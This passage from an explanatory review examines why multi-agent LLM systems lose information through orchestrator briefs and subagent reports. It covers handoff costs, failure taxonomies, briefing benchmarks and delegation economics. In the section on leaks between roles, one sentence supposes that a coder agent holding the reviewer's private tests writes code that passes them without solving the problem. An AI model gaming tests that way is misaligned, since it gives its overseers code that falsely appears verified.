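There is more evidence for δ. He followed 98,768 web addresses that turned up in 600 research runs and recorded whether the agents ever used them. Agents used addresses less often when they arrived in a crowded context. Among addresses that appeared when the agent had only one to three more pages to open, agents used 6.3% if few addresses had come before and 1.3% if more than 250 had. Comparing addresses with similar opportunities left helps separate the effect of crowding from the possibility that harder questions produce more search results. But most search results are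 not findings that a task needs. The median run turned up about 126 addresses and used eight, and if those were the right eight, the agent lost no information it needed.

The two measurements also differ in how much crowding affects them. In the turn right after a search, agents mentioned about a third of the results whether there were 5 or 41, so crowding hardly mattered at that point. But it had a considerable effect on whether they ever used a result. He acknowledges that a single curve can't describe both measurements, yet the formula takes *C* from one and δ from the other.

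He estimated μ from public logs of multi-agent runs labelled with their failures, and the estimate implies that about one brief in 16 is misunderstood. Separating the effect of briefs from the general quality of a system required runs of the same system with different numbers of handoffs, and only one system, Magentic, provided clear evidence of this kind. The method also exaggerates the harm from briefs, because runs that go wrong tend to produce extra handoffs and because the formula treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss even though the subagent usually returns something useful.

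The formula is useful mainly because it makes the argument exact. If crowding follows this kind of curve and every summary loses something, a hierarchy can't increase the number of findings that reach the top. The claim that each level loses nearly half is much less certain.

### Why two or three levels might still be best

He doesn't conclude that everyone should use a single agent. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so a wrong item that gets into it stays there, whereas a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes. A single agent takes in all *N* findings and with them *N* chances of an error. The top agent in a hierarchy takes in only *N*^(1/*k*) reports. If each item is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), the chance that the top agent's context is free of errors is

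(1 − ε)^(*N*^(1/*k*)).

With 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, the two effects combine as follows.

| Levels | Findings that reach the top | Chance of an error-free top context | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two levels are optimal. The optimal number grows very slowly with the size of the task, to three levels for 10,000 findings and four for a million. For the programming sessions in He's data, the model's optimum is two levels at the median size and three for the largest 1%.

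This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a single wrong item ruins the whole task, which He considers too harsh. The second is that a report based on ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding is, which would require the subagent to filter out almost all of its errors before reporting. If every error passed into the reports, the chance of an error-free context would be 13% with two levels, the same as with one.

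Cost is another reason to delegate. A single agent keeps rereading what it has already collected, so its bill rises faster than the number of findings. In 6,567 programming sessions, He found that the number of tokens an agent read grew roughly as the 1.39th power of the number of rounds it worked. A team can therefore collect more findings than one agent on the same budget, and for a large enough task this gain outweighs the information lost in passing findings up. He puts the break-even point at 403 findings. Most sessions fall far below that, with a median of only 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex.

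Agents don't seem to start delegating because their context is filling up, which is the usual reason given for doing so. They started a subagent in 7.8% of 7,244 sessions, usually near the beginning. Doubling the amount of material an agent had already collected made it about 3% less likely to start delegating.

### When a shorter message helps

Ao and colleagues' proof compares a hierarchy with an ideal agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models don't. The main reply to the case against hierarchies is that a summary removes distractions as well as information, so an agent that would overlook a fact on page 80 of a document may do better with a one-page summary that includes it.

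Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, turned this into a formula. Let *M* be everything in one agent's context and *m* the message it passes to the next. The gain from passing on *m* and not the whole of *M* is

H(*M* | *m*) − β Δ(*m*).

The first term is the amount of material the message leaves out, and Δ(*m*) is the part of that material the next agent needed. The weight β rises with the next agent's ability, on the assumption that a stronger model is less easily distracted and can do more with the extra detail. If the next agent receives the full context, both terms are zero and the team behaves like a single agent.

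The researchers tested the idea with three models of increasing ability, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. They compared separate agents that worked through a series of subtasks and passed on short messages with a single agent that worked through the same subtasks and could see its whole history. This comparison separates the effect of shortening the message from that of splitting the task.

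Short messages helped on tasks where little had to be passed on. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one agent finds an object and another does something with it, so the message needs little more than the object's location. Short messages raised the success rate there by 19 percentage points for the weakest model, 16 for the middle one and 2 for the strongest. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks that depend on exact identifiers, times and e-mail addresses, they hurt all three models, by 0.5 to 9 points.

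The travel-planning results fit the theory best. When the score depended on meeting strict requirements across a whole itinerary, short messages raised it by 2 points for the weakest model and 16 for the middle one, but lowered it by 23 for the strongest. Short messages reduced confusion in the weaker models but left out details the strongest could have used.

Yu and colleagues didn't measure the terms of their formula. They judged in advance which tasks would need long messages and treated β as an interpretation of model ability. The comparison also favors the teams, because it forces the single agent to follow a plan designed for several agents. On ALFWorld, the strongest model succeeded 90.3% of the time when it worked alone in its own way, slightly more than the team's 89.5%. All three models are well behind today's best, and if the pattern continues, better models will gain less from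 short messages and lose more when a message omits something.

### Weighing the handoff against the long context

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a way to decide between the two positions for a particular task. The attention tax is the extra errors an agent makes because its context has grown long. The handoff tax is the information lost when an agent condenses its work into a note for a successor. Splitting a long task helps when the fresh agents avoid more attention tax than they incur in handoff tax. If an agent's accuracy never fell as its context filled, every handoff would lose information without any benefit, as it does for Ao and colleagues' ideal agent.

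The model also implies how often agents should hand over. Suppose each handoff carries a penalty *h*, and each step already in the context adds a penalty *a* to every later step. If an agent does *n* steps before handing over, the average penalty per step is *h*/*n* from the handoff plus about *an*/2 from the growing context. This total is lowest when *n* is √(2*h*/*a*). A larger handoff penalty therefore favors fewer, longer-serving agents, while a language model that performs poorly with long contexts needs more frequent handoffs.

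Anchan and Sen tested this with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep a running balance through a series of transactions. Some entries reversed a transaction from up to 12 steps earlier and identified it only by number, so the agent had to know the original amount. They compared one agent working through the whole ledger with a series of agents, each of which handled five transactions and left a short note for the next.

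The single agent failed more often as its context filled, on 2.7% of steps when the context held under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. The chain of agents found the right final balance more often than the single agent at every length tested. Its success rate was 64% against 49% on ledgers with 20 transactions, 18% against 4% with 50, and 10% against zero with 100. From separate measurements of the two taxes, the researchers predicted the chain's success rate to within 9 percentage points. They also predicted that the chain would begin to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions, but they tested no ledgers that short.

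In a separate test, the same model had to solve arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly got worse. But the instructions at the beginning asked for the answer on its own line in a set format, and with the longest texts the model left out that line 25.5% of the time, usually after calculating the right number. A single agent can therefore lose track of a requirement without any handoff.

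The ledger result is strong evidence that a handoff can do more good than harm, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told each agent exactly what to put in the note: the balance, any amounts on hold, and the last 12 transactions. No reversal reached further back than that, so a correct note contained everything the next agent needed. The estimated handoff tax was so small that it might have been zero, whereas He's figures imply that a level loses nearly half of all findings. The two numbers measure different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how well the sender knew what the reader would need. The agents also worked one after another, without an orchestrator, so the result is better evidence for clean contexts than for hierarchies, as is that of Lyu and colleagues.

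In their model, a chain of *L* steps with a handoff between consecutive steps succeeds with a probability of at most *e*^(−(*L*−1)*h*), however good the agents are. If the handoff tax *h* is about 0.036, as in the ledger test, a chain with 100 handoffs would succeed less than 3% of the time. A million-step chain needs a handoff tax of around a millionth or less. In the Tower of Hanoi, agents could achieve that by passing on the position of every disk. A subagent that reports on a supplier's storage can achieve it only if somebody has worked out beforehand which facts the orchestrator will need.

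## The case that failure depends on the task, the design and the model

Experiments so far have had mixed results. One chain of agents made more than a million correct moves in a row, while a relay of five agents did no better than guessing on general-knowledge questions. Some researchers conclude that a hierarchy's losses depend on whether the task divides cleanly, how designers arrange the agents, and how well the underlying model works with others. Such a general claim is easy to defend, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one of these factors and measure the effect.

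### The same teams on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and instructions throughout. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directed three subagents for up to five rounds. In a decentralized team, three agents debated as equals. A hybrid team was a centralized team with some direct discussion between subagents. In an independent team, three agents worked without communicating, and the software joined their answers without comparing them. One model was unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and working arrangement.

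The centralized team is the ordinary hierarchy of orchestrator and subagents. These are its average success rates across the models:

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
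| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

The average change across all six task sets and all four kinds of team was −0.3%, which doesn't show the large gain or the large loss.

Judging by the agents' records, the results seem to have differed so much because a financial question splits into parts that agents can work on separately, while each step in Minecraft depends on the one before. For the financial question, one subagent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different subagents, although looking up the recipe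 took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up effort that the task needed. The orchestrator's mistake was to divide a job that had no separate parts, and a better-worded brief would not have corrected it.

The financial result may overstate the benefit of a hierarchy. Even the independent team, which had no orchestrator, improved on the single agent by 57%, so much of the gain came from having several agents search at once. The teams could also take more steps on the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent could take at most 10, while three subagents taking three steps in each of five rounds could take 45. On the other hand, such short attempts left little room for the hierarchy's main advantage, which is keeping bulky material out of the orchestrator's context.

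Kim and colleagues used their data to build an equation that predicts which arrangement will do best, and its prediction was correct for 87% of the combinations they had held back. They also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and communication still adds overhead. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the two programming benchmarks, though each benchmark had only 20 tasks.

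The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The equation expresses the rule as an interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents. This interaction is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six task sets. The analysis still supports the less surprising finding that systems of every kind do better on tasks where a single agent does well. Command-line tasks are also an exception to the rule, since a single agent succeeded on only 34% of them and adding an orchestrator still made results worse.

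A follow-up test on web research shows that the model matters too. With each of three newer models, the orchestrator and its subagents beat the single agent, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 44% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. The equation had wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three.

### What "error amplification" means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because the paper defines amplification in two ways. The task-level version is a simple ratio,

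*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent),

where *E* is the share of tasks that a system fails. A value above 1 means that the team fails more often. Averaged over all the tasks, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, an independent team 63.0% and a centralized team 53.7%. The ratios are therefore about 1.18 and 1.01.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level version, which uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that a team gives 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half the tasks. This measure had no significant effect of its own on success when the researchers included it in their equation with the other features of a team. The comparison also favours the orchestrator, because the independent agents could not compare their answers, even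 by voting.

The breakdown by type of error bears more directly on miscommunication. Context omission, in which an agent fails to use something established earlier in the task, had a rate of 16% to 25% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams, but 8.3% for centralized teams. Coordination failures, which include misread messages and conflicts over who does what, had a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where subagents also talked to each other. On these short tasks, an orchestrator that compared its subagents' work seems to have recovered more omissions than the extra handoffs caused. That is evidence against the claim that every added level must leave a working system with less information. It does not contradict the proof by Ao and colleagues, which compares a hierarchy with an ideal agent that overlooks nothing.

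In the same study, the number of discussion turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, and more beyond that. The two team sizes are similar, but this may be a coincidence because tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the work.

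### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

To find out how much failure depends on design, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read 150 of the records without a fixed list of faults and developed categories from what they saw. The final list had 14 types of failure in three groups. The paper's percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all the faults recorded.

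| Group | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
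| Checking | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Not all the faults in the second group, which make up a third of the total, are miscommunication, despite the group's name. The largest type, acting against one's own reasoning, needs only one agent. The clearest failures of communication are withholding information, ignoring input and not asking for clarification, which together make up less than 10% of all faults. In one such case, a subagent that handled a phone app had the required username format but didn't send it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the login failed repeatedly.

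The true share of miscommunication could be higher, since an agent may break a requirement that never reached it. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce the same visible fault. They also found that some faults mattered much less than others. Poor checking was common even in successful runs, whereas withheld information appeared almost only in failed ones.

### How far the labels can be trusted

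Sorting faults into 14 types takes judgment, so Cemri and colleagues measured how often people agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three experts separately labelled five records at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds, kappa reached 0.88. That is high, but it is based on 15 records and on labels from experts who had just spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements.

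A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled the full collection. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 74% here since most faults are absent from most runs. The model missed 23% of the faults that the experts had found, and about 17% of the faults it reported were not in the experts' labels. The table's percentages can therefore separate common faults from rare ones, but they are not precise enough to rank faults with similar percentages.

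### What redesigning a team achieved

If design causes failures, changing it should help even when the model stays the same. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. In some runs, the agent playing the product chief ended discussions before the agent playing the chief executive had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A separate redesign, which sent work back for revision until the agent playing the technology chief confirmed that all review comments had been addressed, raised success to 40.6%.

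ChatDev completed 8 tasks with its original design, 11 with the new role descriptions and 13 with the new workflow. Chance could explain differences this small. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, the new workflow raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 91.5%. The evidence from a two-agent mathematics system is firmer because the researchers ran each test six times on 200 problems. A clearer prompt with a checking step raised that system's score by about 5 percentage points. Replacing the two agents with a solver, a coder and a checker helped by a similar amount with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4, so the same redesign can work for one model and not for another.

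Runs with two open models show that design and model interact strongly. Each model did 100 runs in ChatDev and 100 in MetaGPT, a rival system organised like an assembly line. Qwen2.5-Coder failed to recognise that its task was finished in 94 of the ChatDev runs but only 3 of the MetaGPT runs, so the difference came almost entirely from the design. But the model also mattered within ChatDev, where agents ignored each other's input in 2 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder and 42 with CodeLlama, a smaller and older model.

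Most runs in the collection used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are all old models. Anthropic has since withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not remove the failures, because even organisations of capable people fail when their structure is bad. They could not test that prediction with their data.

### Newer models share less, or share better

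Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test across several generations of models. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum and a shared code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that someone has to merge into the main version.

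The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, produced a lot of work that never became part of the game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and only a small share were merged. Agents had often changed the same files in incompatible ways and then abandoned the conflicting changes, a problem that grew with the size of the team.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Anthropic measured sharing as the proportion of code in an agent's files that other agents had written, which was very low for both models. Agents that keep to their own files rarely conflict, but this only postpones the problem that Cognition described, because the separate pieces still have to fit together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

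Anthropic also varied the instructions. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third, the "CEO hierarchy", put one agent in charge and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Every version of the game was bad, with inscrutable controls and a pace too fast for people. This is weak evidence against hierarchies, because the hierarchy seems to have existed only in the prompt, while in a product such as Claude Code the software enforces it. The result suggests that telling one agent to lead is not enough to create a working hierarchy.

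Coordination was easier when the agents didn't depend on each other's work. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 Mythos Preview agents shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Where they searched the same code as agents working separately, they did about as well per token, and the two groups found only 12 of the same flaws.

Another experiment tested groups in which no agent had all the facts. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. A single agent with every fact was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. The groups discussed and voted as equals, so these figures don't apply directly to an orchestrator reading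 reports. Still, the experiment shows that individually capable agents can fail to pool what they know, and that a better model can close much of the gap between a group and a fully informed agent.

### Training agents to work together

Developers train most language models to answer people, not to brief other agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this will change. At the time, developers coordinated agents through long prompts. The prompt for Anthropic's research system, for example, specified the subagents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI compares such prompts to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users no longer needed to add to questions once developers trained models to reason. It likewise expects training by trial and error to teach models when to delegate, how to split a task and how to avoid interfering with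 each other's work.

The economic incentive to use multiple agents is strong. Anthropic's research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal test, although it used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent and about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI concedes that large gains are limited to tasks whose parts need little shared context. It believes most economically valuable tasks are of this kind, but calls the proportion an open question.

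Cemri and colleagues also suggest training agents to infer what other agents need to know. Such training should reduce faults that lower the score, since an orchestrator that writes vague briefs will get worse results and learn to write better ones. It would do less to prevent the loss of requirements that the scoring doesn't cover. If nobody checks whether a recommended supplier keeps its backups in the EU, an orchestrator that leaves out that requirement gets the same reward as one that passes it on. Sonnet 5's results in the game experiment fit Epoch AI's prediction, but they don't show whether training in teamwork or a general rise in ability produced them.

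### When to delegate

Anthropic advises developers to start with a single agent. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. In its guide, it recommends splitting a task by the context each part needs, not by the type of work. Anthropic once assigned the planning, writing, testing and reviewing of software to separate agents, which spent more tokens coordinating than doing the work. The tester lacked the reasons for the writer's choices, so the agents had to pass information back and forth, and it lost accuracy each time. The agent that writes a feature should therefore also write its tests.

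Tasks that suit delegation include researching separate markets, writing two parts of a program whose connection is already specified exactly, and looking things up. An agent adding a feature to a large program, for example, may need to know how an existing part handles logins. Anthropic recommends a subagent for such side questions because answering them doesn't require the whole project's context. One agent should handle successive stages of the same work, as well as parts that need constant adjustment to each other.

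A team of agents can cost less than a single agent, despite using more tokens, if most of those tokens go to a cheaper model. On BrowseComp, a test that requires extensive web research, Claude Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 subagents achieved 96% of Fable 5's own performance at 46% of the cost, according to Anthropic figures reported by the news site The Decoder. The saving depends on how much reading the task requires. BrowseComp takes about 31 million tokens per problem, according to *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a guide by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code. On an easier set of problems that took about 0.37 million tokens each, the Anthropic engineer Lance Martin found that delegation raised the cost by 60% without improving the results.

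Claude Fast's explanation is that each handoff has a roughly fixed cost, while the saving grows with the amount a subagent reads. Suppose Fable 5 writes a brief of 2,000 tokens and Sonnet 5 returns a report of the same length. At the models' standard prices, writing and reading the two messages costs about 16 cents. Sonnet 5 saves $7 for every million tokens it reads in place of Fable 5, so the handoff saves money only if the subagent reads more than about 22,000 tokens. This calculation leaves out mistakes. Using a subagent to read half a million tokens saves $3.50, but that saving is not worthwhile if the report omits a fact that would have changed the recommendation.

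### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of all three views can accept most of the same experiments. They disagree about how far the results extend to ordinary work.

One disagreement is over whether agents can pass instructions down as accurately in ordinary work as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An experiment could settle this for a given kind of task by giving some subagents the orchestrator's brief and others the user's full conversation, then comparing how many requirements each group meets.

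A corresponding problem arises when agents report back up the hierarchy. Unlike the agents in Anchan and Sen's ledger test, an agent investigating something unfamiliar may not know which details matter until it has finished, and the orchestrator may not know either.

The views also differ on whether other agents will catch the errors that remain. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave their code branch the same name, which suggests that they may often make the same mistakes too. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents only made sure that a program ran, even when told to check it thoroughly.

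There is also no agreement on whether stronger models or better checks will remove the losses. Mythos 5's results in the scattered-facts experiment suggest that they will, while the travel-planning results of Yu and colleagues suggest that they won't.

The last disagreement is over whether designers of agent teams should learn from human organisations, which have been passing instructions down and reports up for much longer. Cemri and colleagues think they should, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using research on how firms grow to guide how agent systems are enlarged. Anthropic is more doubtful, because the difficulties of communication are different for agents. A developer can start a subagent with the orchestrator's entire conversation, whereas a manager cannot pass on everything they know to a new employee.

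## How subtasks are misunderstood on the way down

Anthropic reports that in an early version of its research system, the orchestrator wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. All three had followed the brief, which didn't specify a period or divide the work among them. They also couldn't notice the problem, because only the orchestrator had information about what the others were doing.

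### What a faulty brief leaves out or adds

Vagueness is the easiest fault to recognise. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, lists among the common failures roles such as "help me think" and "check this", and helpers with overlapping responsibilities.

Even a specific brief can omit background that only the orchestrator has. The orchestrator will find this hard to notice because the brief makes sense alongside the missing fact in its own context. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing computer-checked mathematics. Its orchestrator can attach notes to a brief, including a list of statements already known to be false. Without that list, a subagent could spend its whole run trying to prove one of them.

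A brief can also contain material meant for another agent, or depend on an answer that another subagent hasn't found yet. Or it can state a goal that the subagent can meet literally without producing a useful result. In the supplier comparison, suppose the brief on reliability asks for "each supplier's uptime percentage". The subagent returns the percentage that each supplier promises in its contract, but the employee needs to know how often each service has actually failed.

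Some faults are simpler mismatches in data format. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) analysed 944 problem reports from 21 projects and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common kind. In one report, a manager agent sent a structured record where the receiving software expected plain text. Software can detect this kind of mismatch automatically, but not that a phrase such as "the semiconductor shortage" has two meanings.

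### When the orchestrator guesses

An orchestrator can also add something false. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), four models looked up simple facts, such as a book's publication year. Each model either searched the web itself or acted as an orchestrator that had to send each item to a copy of itself with web access. For facts older than the models' training data, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator with subagents scored 66%.

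GPT-5 had one of the largest drops, scoring 91% on books from 2026 when it worked alone and 60% when it had to delegate. The request listed titles without saying that they were books, and when GPT-5 wrote a brief, it often added what kind of work they were. These additions were right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones, which it couldn't have known from training.

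One title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's brief was to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same name. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not what the user needed. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, the brief was about a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer.

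A single agent makes wrong guesses too, but it can notice when the search results don't fit the original request. The subagent has only the rewritten question to check them against. Banning such additions would also rule out the correct ones, which help. In another case, adding the author's name to the title *Sebring* led the subagent to the right book.

Faulty briefs probably don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5's accuracy fell even further, from 89% to 35%, on economic growth figures for 2025, although a brief that asks for a country and a year leaves little to misread. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the four, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight comparisons.

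### PerspectiveGap: who needs to know what

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write briefs, without running any subagents. It gave 33 models 110 scenarios, each with a description of a team and a shuffled list of 7 to 13 pieces of information, called fragments. The model had to give each team member only the fragments needed for its job. Each scenario also included a distractor, such as a tip on naming the tags in a prompt, which might help the orchestrator write briefs but is useless to a subagent.

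The teams had two to six members and followed ten layouts, all built around a loop in which one agent produces work and another reviews it. The simplest has a coder and a reviewer. Others add a dispatcher or a scientist, put a planning loop before the coding loop, or run a theory loop alongside it. Another has a supervisor, a student and a librarian. Four of these six basic layouts also have a variant in which several candidates work in parallel. The scenarios range from software to clinical trials and criminal defence.

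Each model did every scenario in two ways, by listing the fragments for each role and by writing the actual briefs. Software scored the briefs by searching them for words and phrases distinctive of each fragment. A brief had to contain at least 70% of these for every fragment the role needed, and less than 30% for any other. The software's results matched human labels in 712 of 716 cases.

A model passed a scenario only if every role received everything it needed and nothing else. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 62.0% of the time across both tasks, and GPT-5.4 nano did worst, at 0.5%. The average was 17.2%. The last three columns below come from the listing task and help explain the pass rates.

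| Model | Passed, both tasks | Passed, listing task | Needed fragments included | Distractor leaks per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 55.5% | 96.2% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 26.4% | 96.3% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.4% | 38.6% | 95.6% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 17.7% | 95.3% | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.5% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 30 |

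All but the weakest of these models included nearly the same share of the needed fragments, but they differed much more in what else they included. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted no more needed fragments than GPT-5.5, but it passed less than half as often and leaked the distractor about once per scenario. A model fails the scenario if it includes a stray tip about tags, but such a tip would rarely ruin a subagent's work, so the pass rates probably understate how well strong models brief subagents.

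Leaks of another role's material are more serious. If a coder's brief includes the private tests meant for the reviewer, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem. In the listing task, the models made an average of 218 leaks of all kinds per 100 scenarios, counting a fragment once for each role that wrongly received it. GPT-5.5 made 49, nearly all involving another role's material. Fable 5 made about 40, but 38 involved only the harmless distractor. Fable 5 therefore leaked less than GPT-5.5, the overall winner, although GPT-5.5 leaked very little when it wrote full briefs.

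Models also left out background that several roles needed. On average across 27 models, they omitted it for 12% to 39% of the agents producing work, depending on the layout, and for 17% to 45% of the reviewers. A reviewer without the background can check whether a program runs but may not be able to tell whether it solves the right problem.

The scoring may exaggerate omissions in the written briefs. Claude Sonnet 5 included 94.4% of the needed fragments when it listed them but only 57.6% when it wrote the briefs. It may have left fragments out of the briefs, or it may have paraphrased them so freely that the scoring software didn't recognise them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring.

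### One faulty brief, step by step

In one scenario, a user wants five agents to solve mathematical optimisation problems. A theorist writes an analysis in THEORY.md, and a coder writes a program and its results in SOLUTION.md. Each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. The theorist needs five fragments: the problem's context, the rule for what to produce, a list of theoretical tools, instructions for working over several turns, and an instruction to report back.

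In this invented example, which combines errors that Sun and colleagues describe, an orchestrator writes a brief for a theorist agent. It correctly includes the rule for what to produce, the tools and the instruction to report back. It then adds a fragment on how to review THEORY.md, because that fragment is also about theory. The fragment was meant for the reviewer, so the theorist now has instructions both to write the analysis and to judge it.

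Next, the orchestrator chooses between two similar fragments about working over several turns, one for each file. It picks the coder's by mistake, so the brief sends the theorist back to SOLUTION.md, the coder's file. In one of the layouts, models sent such near-identical fragments to the wrong role about a quarter of the time. Finally, the orchestrator leaves out the problem's context, which it has just read in the user's request but the theorist hasn't seen.

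The brief still looks orderly, with a goal, a method and a file to work on, but it contains only three of the five fragments the theorist needs, plus two that belong to other agents. If the other four briefs are perfect, the team has received 18 of the 20 fragments it needs, along with the two leaks. Sun and colleagues' partial-credit score subtracts leaks and omissions from correct inclusions, giving (18 − 2 − 2) / 20, or 70%, while the strict score is a fail.

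With 12 useful fragments and five roles, the orchestrator has 60 decisions to make, not counting the distractor. If each decision independently had a 99% chance of being right, the orchestrator would get all 60 right and pass only 55% of the time. At the omission rates of the stronger models, a team that needs 20 fragments would be missing about one, so up to one brief in five would lack something. He estimates that fewer briefs, one in 16, are misunderstood, perhaps because subagents can often work around a gap.

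Sun and colleagues also told three weaker models to write down what each subagent needed, and why, before writing the briefs, but none of the models passed more often. Reminding a model to think about the reader is evidently not enough when it can list a role's needs but can't write a brief that meets them.

### Splitting work that has a hidden order

Even a clear and complete brief is useless if the orchestrator sends it too early. *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of difficult research questions: what is the part number of the oil filter cap for the most expensive 2020 Toyota SUV whose battery has the same chemistry as the 2021 Toyota Aqua's?

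The orchestrator needed to find the Aqua's battery chemistry first, then the matching SUVs, then the most expensive of them, and only then the cap. Instead, it guessed several vehicles, including the Land Cruiser and the Highlander Hybrid, and sent subagents in parallel to find the cap for each. Those briefs were clear, but a subagent could have answered any of them correctly without helping the orchestrator determine which vehicle the question was about.

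Gottesman and colleagues call this "bad orchestration", a category that also covers briefs that are too broad, redundant subagents and endless rounds of checking. Their other six categories are:

- poor use of tools
- losing track of constraints
- applying the wrong criterion to a relevant source
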